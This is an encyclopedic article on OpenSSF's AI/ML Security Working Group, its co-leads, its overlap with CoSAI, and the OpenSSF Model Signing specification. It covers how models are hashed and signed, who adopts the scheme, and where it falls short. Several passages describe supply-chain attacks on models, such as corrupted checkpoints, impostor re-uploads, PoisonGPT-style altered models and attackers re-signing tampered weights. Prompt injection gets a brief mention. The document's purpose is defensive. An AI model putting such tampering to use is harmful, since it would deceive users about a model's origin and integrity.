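# Leadership of OpenSSF's AI/ML Security Working Group and its model-signing work

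## The working group and its two co-leads

The AI/ML Security Working Group is part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body that works to secure open-source software. Its two co-leads are Jay White of Microsoft and Mihai Maruseac, who worked at Google when the group elected him in October 2023 and had moved to OpenAI by May 2026. The group aims to make open-source AI safer to build and use, which its members call "security for AI", and to use AI to find and fix weaknesses in other open-source software, which they call "AI for security". It is best known for a specification for cryptographically signing AI models, which lets people who download a model check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since.

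The public record shows no change of co-lead since that election. Both names appear in a June 2024 copy of OpenSSF's README for the group (the front page of its GitHub repository) and in an October 2025 copy of the whole repository. In December 2025, White called Maruseac "my co chair" on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2025). The programme of Open Source Summit North America (2026) lists both men on a May panel about the group's work, with Maruseac listed under OpenAI, and the host of a July 2026 OpenSSF podcast episode introduced Maruseac as the group's lead. Maruseac changed jobs between September 2025, when the speaker list in OpenSSF's *Tech Talk Securing AI Lifecycle* (2025) had him as a staff software engineer at Google, and the May 2026 panel.

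### Where the group sits

Member organisations fund OpenSSF. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists a governing board, a Technical Advisory Council (TAC), a staff, and a set of working groups and projects. The TAC approves new working groups and receives their reports. A working group has a broad subject and considerable freedom over its agenda. A special interest group (SIG) is a smaller team with one task, normally inside a working group. The founders of the AI/ML Security Working Group spent much of the summer of 2023 on this distinction because the TAC was not sure that they needed a working group.

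### Why a downloaded model is hard to trust

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. A large model has billions of them. Most people who use open models never train one. They download the files from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face or Kaggle where anyone can publish models.

Ordinary software packages carry a similar risk because they can contain malware, but an expert can at least read a package's code. Maruseac said in the July 2026 episode that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious, and that the problem shows only when the model runs. He also thought the files were so large that nobody would bother to check them. He listed three ways a bad copy can reach a user: an insider tampers with the model during training, an insider tampers with it at the hub, or a stranger downloads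 it and uploads it again under another name.

He said that all three had happened. For example, several Hugging Face accounts offer Meta's Llama models, but only one belongs to Meta. He said the others belong to security researchers who want to prove that a familiar name is not enough. In another case, interns sabotaged fellow interns' work by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved state from partway through training. Training restarted from the corrupted checkpoint, and the finished model had poor accuracy.

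The group's solution uses two standard tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. A publisher could post the hash next to the model, but an attacker who can replace the model on a hub can probably replace the hash as well. With a digital signature, the publisher uses a private key to compute a value from the hash, which anyone with the matching public key can check but not forge. If someone alters the model afterwards, the check fails. Maruseac calls the result a "chain of custody" between the training of a model and its use.

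### A slow approval and an election held again

The group first met on 19 May 2023. According to the 2023 meeting notes in OpenSSF's repository, fifteen people came, including White and Maruseac. Nigel Brown of Stacklok, a software-security start-up, chaired the meeting, and three of his colleagues also attended. The others were from Google, Microsoft, IBM, F5, VMware, Lockheed Martin, the Atlantic Council and the Linux Foundation.

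Participants disagreed from the start about what to work on. David A. Wheeler of the Linux Foundation proposed starting with the use of AI to write secure code and detect vulnerabilities. He put the security of AI systems themselves second and said the group might never get to it, because it was a largely unsolved research problem. Michael Scovetta of Microsoft thought the group was best placed to work on that harder subject, while Maia Hamin of the Atlantic Council preferred Wheeler's order. Wheeler then conceded that one part of the harder subject, protecting the supply chain that produces a model, did have real solutions. Maruseac said he had already experimented with applying SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built, to AI training. In hindsight, that exchange foreshadowed the group's main product, model signing, although nobody at the meeting proposed it.

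Approval took almost four months. The Linux Foundation already had an AI body, LF AI & Data, with its own machine-learning security committee, so the obvious objection was that the new group would duplicate existing work. In late June the founders learned that they needed a sponsor on the TAC and a more explicit charter. White, Sal Kimmich and Christine Abernathy of F5 took charge of a document explaining how the group would differ from similar groups. The TAC liked the document, but the notes of 12 July list "general hesitation" and a feeling that the group was not different enough. Brown had first described the reception as generally negative, but he struck the words out and wrote that he stood corrected.

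Participants discussed merging with the LF AI & Data committee, or continuing without approval and with fewer resources. David Edelsohn of IBM asked everyone to stop discussing process and talk about AI security. By the end of August, the notes included the comment "Lots of enthusiasm, light on work". The TAC approved the group anyway on 5 September 2023.

The next day White argued that the group needed a co-lead. Dan Appelquist of Snyk, a TAC member, agreed, and Brown committed to setting up a vote. The group accidentally ran two voting processes because it had opened separate GitHub pages for choosing a lead and choosing co-leads. The notes of the 27 September meeting still contain a crossed-out line congratulating the new co-leads. Those present saw no clear way to repair the result, so they apologised and gave everyone two more weeks to vote again. Neither White nor Maruseac is on that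 meeting's attendance list.

The second vote stood. The 11 October notes list White and Maruseac as the winners and include thanks to Brown for getting the group that far. They don't include vote totals or the other candidates' names, so there is no way to tell how close the contest was or whether the voided vote had the same result.

By the end of the year, the attendance lists had grown to include Dell Technologies, Red Hat, Nokia, Mastercard, Verizon, Snyk, GitHub, Chainguard, Mercado Libre and HiddenLayer, along with several small security firms and a few people with no company affiliation. Attendance is weak evidence of commitment, since many of these names appear only once or twice. Google, Microsoft, IBM, F5 and Stacklok attended regularly.

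### What a lead may do

The group adopted its charter on 4 March 2024, five months after the election, and the charter makes the two posts unequal. The lead runs discussions, seeks consensus, calls a vote on technical matters when consensus fails, coordinates the group's communications, and approves the rules for contributing. The co-lead supports the lead and steps in on discussions, votes and communications when the lead is away. Nobody seems to apply this distinction. The README lists both men under "Co-Chairs", with White's name first, while Maruseac had the title of lead on the July 2026 podcast.

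The working group decides by consensus by default. If it votes, each member has one vote, and the quorum and majority rules depend on the group's Collaborators, contributors who have earned the right to edit its documents and code or to direct its agenda. A majority of existing Collaborators must approve each new one. A meeting has a quorum when at least half of the Collaborators attend, and a majority of those attending decides. An electronic vote without a meeting needs a majority of all Collaborators. The wording leaves it unclear whether attendees who aren't Collaborators may also vote. If a vote doesn't settle a matter, the lead may refer it to the TAC.

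These rules may matter less than they seem to, because the group has made at least two decisions unanimously. Maruseac and White (2024), in *Spotlight on the OpenSSF AI/ML Working Group*, reported that the group voted unanimously to create the SIG that developed model signing. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026), the group's report to the TAC, records that it was also unanimous in setting up a SIG for automated bug-finding systems.

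A lead's power also has limits. The governing board must approve any budget, and amending the charter requires the approval of two thirds of the Collaborators and the consent of the TAC. Anyone may take part, whether or not they or their employer belong to OpenSSF, and the group may not exclude people because they work for a competitor. However, the charter sets no term of office or election procedure for the leads, which may be why one election has lasted so long. It also doesn't limit how many Collaborators can come from a single company.

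OpenSSF grades its working groups by maturity, and this one is probably now at "sandbox level", the entry grade. The README gives that grade, but the notes of 6 September 2023 and the charter both list the group as "incubating". The README label is more recent. It is absent from the June 2024 copy, but it appears in a copy of OpenSSF's *AI/ML Security WG* stored in November 2024 and was still there in October 2025. OpenSSF's *AI/ML Security*, the group's official web page, shows no grade. The change may reflect a renaming of the grades more than a demotion, since neither the README nor the charter mentions the group moving down.

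### Two different routes to the job

Maruseac is an engineer with a doctorate from the University of Massachusetts Boston in differential privacy, a way of adding noise to data or calculations so that nobody can work out facts about one individual. He worked on building it into machine learning before he joined Google. There he created the security team for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and then moved to the Google Open Source Security Team. He also became a maintainer of GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that maps which software components depend on which others, and co-led a workstream of Google's Secure AI Framework. UC OSPO Network's *Mihai Maruseac*, a speaker biography from his Google years, lists him as chair of both the working group and the model-signing project. He now works on privacy and security at OpenAI.

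His aims have stayed fairly steady. In October 2023 he told the group that he wanted to strengthen the AI supply chain, and that the resulting model should be safe as well as signed. In July 2026 he described an ideal in which every product of a training pipeline has a signature and a record of what went into it. Engineers could then load those records into GUAC, mark a dataset as out of date, and get a list of all the models that need retraining. He thought this might be a few years off, depending on how many people contribute.

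OASIS Open's *2025 OASIS Board Candidate* (2025), White's election statement for the standards body's board, lists six years handling information and communications security in the US Army, followed by jobs at PwC, the law firm DLA Piper, and VMware, where he was a director of technology risk advisory. He has a doctorate in information assurance and works on open-source strategy at Microsoft, in the office of Azure's chief technology officer. He told the OpenSSF podcast in December 2025 that he first encountered open source through risk assessments and licence compliance, and that Microsoft hired him for his ability to bring together teams that did not talk to each other.

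At the group's meeting on 6 September 2023, the day after the TAC gave its approval, he insisted that the mission, strategy and charter come before anything else. He says his goal is now standardisation. He recalled that people in the field at first feared standards would slow them down, but said they had since begun to see standards as a help. He would like signing to spread from models to all kinds of digital files.

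White also holds that AI security is mostly old security. He said there is "nothing new under the sun" and gave the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads, much as attackers have long slipped commands into database queries. The comparison is useful up to a point, but programmers can dependably prevent database injection by keeping commands separate from data, whereas a language model takes in both as one stream of text. Wheeler had warned the group in May 2023 that he knew of no complete defence against hostile inputs to AI systems. White's view fits signing much better, because the group could reuse methods that already protect ordinary software.

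In the same interview White stressed that he spoke for himself, and not for Microsoft, OASIS or OpenSSF.

### The overlap with the Coalition for Secure AI

Both co-leads also work in the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under OASIS Open that publishes guidance on securing AI systems. White joined the OASIS board in July 2023, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS Welcomes Prominent Board Members from Cisco, Microsoft, and University of Oslo* (2023). This was before CoSAI existed and three months before he became a co-lead. In his 2025 statement, he says he helped propose and establish CoSAI, and he counts the link between its supply-chain workstream and the OpenSSF group as a promise kept. Members re-elected him to the board for a term ending in 2027, according to OASIS Open's *Announcing the Results of the 2025 OASIS Board Elections* (2025).

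That workstream, the first of CoSAI's four, covers the origin of models and the risks of using models made by others. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) names White as a lead with Andre Elizondo of Wiz and Matt Maloney of Cohere. Maruseac takes part but does not lead, though he contributed to its origin. On OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2024), David LaBianca of Google, one of CoSAI's founders, traced CoSAI's interest in the subject to conversations with White, Maruseac and others at Google. White also sat on CoSAI's governing board at that time. CoSAI's *Leadership Team*, as archived in November 2026, no longer lists him there and shows Nicholas Butts in Microsoft's seat and Nick Hamilton in OpenAI's.

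LaBianca's idea was for OpenSSF to work out how to make a verifiable statement about a model, and for CoSAI to find out which statements companies need, such as the region the training data came from. White attends both bodies and can carry those answers between them. The overlap also lowers the risk of two rival standards for the same job, the duplication that worried the TAC in 2023. By early 2026 the group had started meeting every two weeks with CoSAI and several similar bodies.

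It also raises a question of independence. In a November 2025 white paper on signing models, White's CoSAI workstream recommended the OpenSSF group's own tool as the best option. In its next report to the TAC, the OpenSSF group credited the white paper with helping industry adoption. A reader who assumed the two bodies were independent would give the recommendation too much weight, because White helped lead the work on it and also co-leads the group behind the tool.

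There are real checks on this. White's two fellow leads work for other companies, and CoSAI opens its technical work to any developer free of charge. In 2024, a steering committee with chairs from IBM and Anthropic took on the oversight of releases (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee to Advance AI Security*, 2024). The OpenSSF group's own mission document also discloses that both co-leads take part in the workstream. The recommendation may well be right, but it is closer to a second statement from the same circle than to an outside review.

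In 2023 the group's co-leads came from Google and Microsoft, which are direct competitors. With Maruseac's new job, they now come from Microsoft and OpenAI, and Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors. OpenSSF's general policies bind the working group, but the group's own charter has no rule on conflicts of interest or on where the two leads may work.

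## How the model-signing specification was made and how it works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the specification the group published in June 2025, grew out of a Google project. The code is in the repository *Model Transparency* (2023), which is listed as dating from 23 August 2023, about two weeks before the TAC approved the working group. The repository was first under Google's name and later moved to Sigstore, an OpenSSF project that lets people sign software with a login identity instead of a long-lived key.

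Maruseac told the group on 25 October 2023 that Google was about to announce the work, and Google published a blog post on it that month. The post compared training a model to building a program, and training data to the outside components that go into the build, and argued that the tools that protect ordinary software should protect models too. A Sigstore signature would show users that they had the exact model the trainer uploaded, and a SLSA record would describe how the trainer had made it. Google said signatures would expose attacks like PoisonGPT, in which researchers altered an open model to repeat a falsehood and uploaded it under a name close to the original publisher's, because a tampered model would either fail the signature check or be traceable to the attacker. But a signature can be traced only to a login account, which an attacker can create for the purpose.

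Other companies were soon involved. Eoin Wickens of HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, joined the group's meeting of 8 November 2023 as a newcomer. According to the notes in OpenSSF's repository, he had been talking to Laurent Simon of Google, and HiddenLayer and NVIDIA were working on a "standard for signing all files in a model". The notes also mention support for several kinds of keys and certificates, and faster hashing for large models, and all of these ideas ended up in OMS.

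Version 1.0 of the Python library took another seventeen months. The size of the models was one of the difficulties. In May 2024, Sigstore's README included benchmarks of two ways to hash a model's folder, one of which split the files into 1 GB pieces so that many processors could work at once. According to Sigstore's release notes (*Releases*), the developers were still testing piece sizes in the last versions before 1.0, and they also replaced the format of the signed data.

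*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the library on 4 April 2025. The specification followed on 25 June. In October 2025, version 1.1.0 added support for hardware keys and private Sigstore servers, and version 1.1.1 soon fixed a bug that broke signing with the library's default settings. By June 2026 no version 1.2 or 2.0 had appeared, and the official documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing*, still listed version 1.1.1. Development seems to have continued, since Red Hat's *rh model signing*, a preview build available in May 2026, has commands that 1.1.1 lacks, including one that signs a model inside a container registry.

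### The project's leads

The April announcement names Wickens and NVIDIA's Martin Sablotny and Daniel Major as co-leads of model signing alongside Maruseac. The same four wrote the June announcement of OMS.

Major leads security work at NVIDIA on code signing and on the keys and certificates that devices rely on, and at BlackBerry he had a key role in moving the phone division to Android. Sablotny, also at NVIDIA, looks for gaps in AI security. He has a doctorate in computing science from Glasgow and did security research in the German military. Wickens's background was in studying attacks, as HiddenLayer's director of threat intelligence and a specialist in taking malware apart.

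Maruseac, co-lead of the working group, brought Google's existing code to the project and, judging by the release notes, did much of the programming. The notes for 0.3.0, a test version released shortly before 1.0, list 47 changes, and 27 of them are his. Many are small clean-ups, but one is the new format for the signed data.

In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) thank Simon and Rich Harang by name, along with contributors at Google, HiddenLayer, NVIDIA, Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft. They don't say who did what, so the list suggests broad interest but doesn't show whether the contributors did equal work.

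### From a folder of files to one signature

A model is usually a folder containing weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives reasons against the two obvious ways to sign a folder, which are to sign each file separately or to pack all the files together and sign the package. If each file has its own signature, someone could combine genuine files from different versions of a model, and every signature would still be valid. A user who needs only part of a packaged model must download and check all of it.

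OMS instead uses one signature over a list of hashes. The library produces it in five steps:

1. It hashes each file, normally with an algorithm called SHA-256. For large files it can hash fixed-size pieces, called shards, which are 1 GB by default.
2. It lists every file or shard with its hash. This list is the manifest.
3. It writes the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard record that ties a claim to a particular piece of software or data.
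4. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in a DSSE envelope. The initials stand for Dead Simple Signing Envelope, and the format does little more than keep data and signature in one file.
5. It places the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, a file that also carries what a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

The result is a small separate file, called `model.sig` by default, that travels with the model. The model's own files stay as they were.

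Red Hat also objected that signing a model as one package forces a publisher to sign everything again after a small change. OMS largely has the same problem, because changing any file changes the manifest, which must then be signed again. But OMS improves hashing, which takes most of the time for a large model, by letting many processors share the work.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the white paper that recommends OMS, explains the choice of formats. Maruseac was one of its editors, and Wickens and Sablotny contributed, so it is good evidence of the designers' reasoning. The designers kept the signature outside the model because they would otherwise have had to adapt a growing number of model formats. They decided against writing the manifest in SPDX, an international standard for listing software components, or in the format that container images use, because they found that both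 did more than a signature needs. For the envelope, older standards such as PKCS#7 offered more features but made signatures larger and programming harder.

An in-toto statement makes a claim, called the predicate, about a thing, called the subject. The project's documents differ on what the subject is. According to the README of Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the subjects are a list of file paths and hashes. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a contributor with the GitHub name ralphbean wrote that the subject is a single root hash for the whole model.

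The contributor is right about the current format. Since version 1.0, the subject has been one root hash, which the library computes from the hashes in the manifest, and the predicate has held the list of files. Sigstore's documentation likewise refers to a "custom predicate that identifies all the components of the model". The README's sentence fits the test versions, which listed the files as subjects and left the predicate unused. The change is useful because other signed records, such as a SLSA record of the model's training, can refer to the whole model by one short hash.

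### Sigstore, keys and certificates

Users can trust a signature only as far as they can trust that the key belongs to the publisher. Traditionally, the publisher has to protect a private key for years and replace it if it leaks, but Sigstore removes most of that work.

A person who signs with Sigstore logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the provider issues a token that proves the login. Sigstore's certificate authority accepts the token and issues a certificate that ties the signing key to the person's identity. An automated training pipeline can do the same with its own identity, for example from GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.

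Sigstore then records the signing in a transparency log, a public record that it can add to but not delete from. The bundle includes proof of the log entry. Because the entry shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid, users can still check the model long after the certificate expires. A company can also use the log to find misuse, such as a rogue employee signing a model in its name.

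Someone has to check the log, however. The README advises publishers to watch it for their own identity, and Sigstore was still developing a tool for this in October 2025. Google wrote in April 2025 that the log makes it impossible to show different users different versions of a model. That seems too strong, because an attacker with a publisher's login could sign two versions, and the log would record both without stopping anyone from downloading either.

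The short life of the certificate also depends on Sigstore's own code. Chainguard, a software-security company, reported in *No, not RSA-2048* a flaw that turned a single stolen login token into permanent signing access, which short-lived certificates are meant to prevent.

Publishers who don't want Sigstore's public service have several alternatives:

- A bare key pair, with no certificate. The user must get the public key from a source they trust.
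- A certificate, which the publisher can issue to itself or get from a public or company authority.
- A hardware device that holds the private key, which the library reaches through a standard interface called PKCS #11.
- A private Sigstore server, which a company runs for itself.

All the signing methods produce the same kind of bundle, and only the material for checking the signature differs. Maruseac and colleagues kept the alternatives so that organisations could adopt OMS without changing how they manage keys. This was probably necessary, since a large company with its own certificate authority is unlikely to replace it just to sign models. But signing with an ordinary key creates no entry in Sigstore's log, so a thief could use a stolen key without leaving a public trace.

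Sigstore and Google both recommend Sigstore as the default, and the command-line tool uses it unless the user picks another method. CoSAI supports short-lived certificates by citing the SolarWinds attack as a case of leaked keys, but such certificates would not have stopped that attack. The attackers got malicious code into SolarWinds' build system, and the company then signed the result itself.

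### Checking a model

To check a Sigstore signature, a user supplies the model, the signature file, the identity they expect and the login provider behind it. The library checks that the signature is valid and comes from that identity. It then reads the manifest from the bundle, hashes the files on disk, and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. It can detect from the bundle whether the publisher hashed whole files or shards.

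Signing works with default settings, but according to Sigstore's documentation, there are "no sensible defaults" for checking a signature, because users must at least choose the method. If they choose Sigstore, they must also decide whose signature they will accept.

Suppose a publisher releases a model with a configuration file, a tokenizer file and a single 15 GB file of weights. If the library hashes whole files, the manifest has three entries. With 1 GB shards, it has 17 entries, 15 for the weights and one for each small file. Both manifests protect the same data, but sharding allows up to 15 processors to hash the weights at the same time.

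If someone changes one byte of the weights, the library rejects the model. With whole-file hashing, the hash of the weights no longer matches the manifest. With shards, one of the fifteen hashes no longer matches, which also shows which gigabyte contains the change. The attacker can't get the model accepted by writing the new hash into the manifest, because the signature covers the manifest and would then fail.

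Red Hat ran a similar test on IBM's two-billion-parameter Granite 3.2 model. The engineers signed the model, verified it successfully, deleted its configuration file and tried to verify it again. The tool stopped with the error "Signature mismatch". This wording was a little misleading because the signature was still valid, but a file was missing. Version 1.1.0 added details of what had failed.

In Red Hat's run, the tool didn't accept an incomplete folder, even though the manifest holds enough information to check only some of the files. This also limits one of the advantages that CoSAI saw in a manifest. A hub may offer the same weights in several file formats, and CoSAI argued that a user who needs only one format could check just those files.

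If someone adds a file to the example model's folder, the library rejects the model because the manifest doesn't list that file. The rule matters because some model formats can run code when a program loads them, so a planted file could do harm even if every original file were intact. Since version 1.1.0, users have been able to tell the tool to ignore unsigned files. This is convenient when the folder contains harmless notes, but users must then make sure that no program loads the unsigned files.

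The hardest case is an attacker who alters the weights, deletes the old signature and signs the altered copy. The new manifest matches the altered files and the new signature is mathematically valid, so only the signer's identity is wrong. Verification fails if the user specifies the original publisher's identity, but it passes if the user copies the expected identity from the attacker's download page. With a bare key, it also passes if the user takes the public key from the attacker.

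### Why the format needed its own specification

Until June 2025 the format was whatever the Python library produced. This had already caused trouble when version 1.0 couldn't check signatures from test version 0.2 that some organisations had put into production. The developers restored support in version 1.0.1 by reproducing the old behaviour "bug for bug". NVIDIA was probably one of these early users, because it had been signing models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, the month before version 1.0 appeared.

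A written specification is more stable for publishers than a particular release of one program, and it lets programmers working in other languages implement the same thing. Maruseac and colleagues called OMS "implementation-agnostic", presented the Python library as a reference implementation, and said they planned other integrations.

A developer later wrote a version in the Go programming language, presented it to the model-signing SIG on 11 February 2026 and offered to donate it to Sigstore, most of whose main components are in Go. A user had already asked for a Go version so that Go programs could sign models without calling Python. The Model Validation Operator, an existing tool that continuously checks models, had to start the Python command-line program each time. The Go version supports Sigstore, keys and certificates, and its automated tests confirm that it and version 1.1.1 of the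 Python library can check each other's signatures. This is the best evidence so far that OMS works as a format independently of the Python library. However, the README of *model transparency go* repeats the outdated sentence about subjects from the Python project's README, so a programmer who relied on either could still implement the format incorrectly.

The contributors have also had to decide how much the signature should contain. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues expected to add details such as training data sources and hardware to the OMS format itself. Later, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argued for keeping such details in separate attestations, which are signed statements about the model that other people can add over time. For example, a security team might add a scan result months after release. If the original signature covered the file that collects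 these statements, each addition would invalidate the signature. But leaving the file out means someone could delete an attestation without invalidating the model's signature. In response, ralphbean said that users who need a particular attestation should refuse any model without it.

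## Who signs models, and what a signature does not show

NVIDIA, IBM, Cohere and Google (through its model hub, Kaggle) are the known adopters of OMS. Employees of all four helped develop the format or write the CoSAI white paper that recommends it, so there is little sign yet of adoption by organizations that had no part in either.

### NVIDIA and Kaggle

NVIDIA was the first to sign its models. It says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac gave a later date, April, in OpenSSF's July 2026 podcast episode, and Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* gives July 2025. March is probably right, because it is NVIDIA's own date and CoSAI repeats it. Version 1.0 of the library appeared in April and NVIDIA announced its signing in July, which would explain the other two dates.

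NVIDIA signs models with its own private key just before publishing them, and a "Signed" badge appears on each model's page. An insider could alter a model after training but before it is signed, so CoSAI advises signing as early as possible. The signature names NVIDIA even when another company trained the model. NVIDIA's example of the badge is on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. A user who checks the signature learns that NVIDIA released that copy, but has to trust that NVIDIA received it intact from Meta. Users following NVIDIA's instructions download its certificate from an NGC server. An attacker who controlled NGC could in principle replace the model, signature and certificate together, although a user who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice.

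It is harder to date when Kaggle began signing models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) describes an "experiment" and a prototype, although its introduction lists Kaggle among the hubs that had integrated OMS. Pearcy wrote in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (July 2025) that Google was still prototyping. A year later, Maruseac described a working system in which Kaggle's upload library signs each model and Kaggle's servers verify the signature. He didn't say when it went live or how many models it covers.

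In the prototype, authors upload models as usual and the signing happens in the background. Kaggle acts as the login provider, so the certificate names the author's Kaggle account. This is convenient, but it means the hub itself confirms the signer's identity. An attacker who took over Kaggle's login system could sign an altered model in the author's name, and the author might find out only by watching Sigstore's log. CoSAI wrote that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model, but that is true only if the hub doesn't control the signer's identity.

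### IBM, Cohere and Hugging Face

IBM began signing models with Granite 4.0, released on 2 October 2025. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that IBM called these the first models in the world to be cryptographically signed and certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. NVIDIA had already been signing models for six months, so IBM can only have been first to combine signing with certification. IBM still describes signing as "experimental" and warns that later changes may break it. On 30 October, Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) that it had signed all its Command models on Hugging Face.

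OpenSSF told the TAC that IBM and Cohere had adopted signing as part of the work on the CoSAI white paper. Both companies had started before the paper came out on 18 November, so the published version can't have persuaded them. Taking part in the work may have influenced them, since a Cohere employee helped lead it and two IBM employees contributed.

Hugging Face has no equivalent of Kaggle's system. In the discussion about naming attestations, ralphbean noted that the hub couldn't sign the files it received, and that the OMS roadmap included approaching the company about this. For now, an OMS signature on Hugging Face is an ordinary file in the model's folder.

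Hugging Face has an older feature that lets authors sign individual commits, the recorded changes to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the site's own "verified" label. Nobody seems to have published a similar count of models with OMS signatures, or of users who check them. The 0.21% figure can't be used as an estimate because it is too old and covers a different kind of signature.

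### Who checks the signatures

A signature protects users only if someone checks it, and checking has made less progress than signing. In July 2026 Maruseac said that PyTorch and JAX, two widely used machine-learning libraries, might in future verify models before loading them. He also suggested that volunteers add verification to tools like Ollama, which downloads a model automatically the first time a script needs it. Red Hat offers both signing and verification, but its *Release Notes* label the feature a technology preview.

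Company servers have much the same gap. Kliukovkin wrote in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) that publishers had begun to sign models but that enforcement when servers download them "remains manual". He has proposed adding enforcement to KServe, a platform for running models on clusters of servers, and KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal.

Speed doesn't seem to be the obstacle. In Kliukovkin's test, a 140 GB download took about 37 minutes. Hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing them afterwards added 53%. He didn't measure how long it takes to check the signature itself, but that time doesn't grow with the size of the model.

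Under his proposal, a server in strict mode would refuse any model without a signature. This matters because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. Most users can't be this strict yet, and if they routinely accept unsigned models, a deleted signature won't look suspicious.

### The CoSAI white paper

*Signing ML Artifacts*, which CoSAI's governing board approved on 29 September 2025, bases its advice on signed claims. A producer signs a claim about a model, and a user decides whether to trust the producer's identity and then checks the signature. If the claim proves false, the user trusts that producer less in future. A claim may be that the files are unchanged, that a certain process produced the model, or that the model has some property, such as a benchmark score. OMS signatures currently cover only the claim that the files are unchanged.

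CoSAI compared OMS with whole signing systems as well as file formats. It found that Notary, a signing project for containers, needs Docker or similar tools, while most machine-learning developers prefer to serve models as self-contained files. Amazon's AWS Signer would tie a publisher to Amazon's cloud. OMS works with any of the usual ways of managing keys, and NVIDIA was already using it. These reasons are sensible, but CoSAI gave no measurements to support its other objection to Notary, that it cannot scale to large models.

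CoSAI sets out three maturity levels:

1. **Basic artifact integrity.** The publisher signs the model as a sealed object, which ties its contents to the publisher's identity.
2. **Signature chaining and lineage.** Signatures also link the model to the models and other components it came from, so a user can trace a fine-tuned model back to its base model.
3. **Structured attestations and policy.** Detailed signed records describe how the producer made and tested the model, and the user's systems automatically apply rules about which models may run.

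The model signing that NVIDIA, IBM and Cohere have announced fits the first level. CoSAI members have since started work on a version that connects the levels to SLSA.

The white paper lists sixteen leads, editors and contributors. At least five had worked on OMS or led the group behind it: White, Maruseac, Wickens, Sablotny and Stefan Berger of IBM, who contributed code to the library. The other eleven include three people from Thomson Reuters and two from Wiz, so the paper does not come only from the developers.

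### Why publishing a hash is not enough

Some developers see no need to sign models, because a publisher could post the model's hash instead. A company that releases a model as a torrent does this automatically, since the link contains a hash.

A hash doesn't show who published a model, and an attacker can replace the hash along with the files. If the user gets the hash from somewhere the attacker can't reach, such as the publisher's own website, it protects that one model about as well as a signature would. But the user needs a new trusted hash for every release, whereas one trusted key or identity covers all the publisher's later models, wherever they are stored.

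Publishers could instead sign a plain list of hashes, as Linux distributions have done for years. This would work, and OMS is largely the same idea. OMS adds a common format for nested folders and very large files, and the option of signing with a login identity.

### What a valid signature misses

A valid signature doesn't prove that a model is safe. If an attacker poisons the training data or corrupts the weights before signing, the publisher signs the bad model and every later signature check succeeds. Google (2025) promised that users can trust a signed model provided nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

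Pearcy, writing for HiddenLayer, recommends scanning models as well as signing them. HiddenLayer sells a scanner, so it stands to gain from this advice, but the advice is sound. A scanner can find malicious code in a model's files, although harmful behaviour trained into the weights is much harder to find.

CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance or fairness. But it wrongly says that the ability to enforce integrity and trace a model's lineage makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If a faulty model does harm, the signature helps show that the producer released exactly that model.

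Users also need a trustworthy source for the signer identity they should expect. For a Granite model, that identity is the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com together with IBM's login service. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage could still substitute an older model with a known flaw, or a different model from the same publisher, and the signature would be valid. He proposes checking the model's name and, where possible, its version, as well as the signer.

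Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the files the publisher signed. Someone else has stored the weights with fewer bits so that a large model fits on an ordinary computer. The publisher's signature doesn't match the new file. The person who made the copy can sign it, but this shows only who made it, not whether it is faithful to the original.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether an outsider could check a quantized copy by repeating the quantization and comparing the results. They were able to assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None of the 198 recorded enough information for an exact repeat, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment used to make the copy.

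Many of these files may be reproducible, so the result is less serious than it sounds. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories and could reproduce only one using the details in the publisher's description. After they supplied two missing details, the precision of each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, they reproduced seven exactly on a standard x86 processor. This suggests that better records would solve much of the problem, although all four repositories came from one publisher and the success rate may not hold elsewhere.

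### A tool that reported success after failure

Version 1.0 of the library had a serious fault in its command-line tool. When verification failed, the tool printed both a failure message and a success message and returned the exit code for success, according to Sigstore's release notes. A person might have noticed the contradiction, but an automated pipeline usually checks only the exit code, so it would have accepted a tampered model. The developers fixed this in version 1.0.1. An earlier test version had already needed a fix to make the tool stop after a failed check, so the tests for 1.0 should probably have caught the fault.

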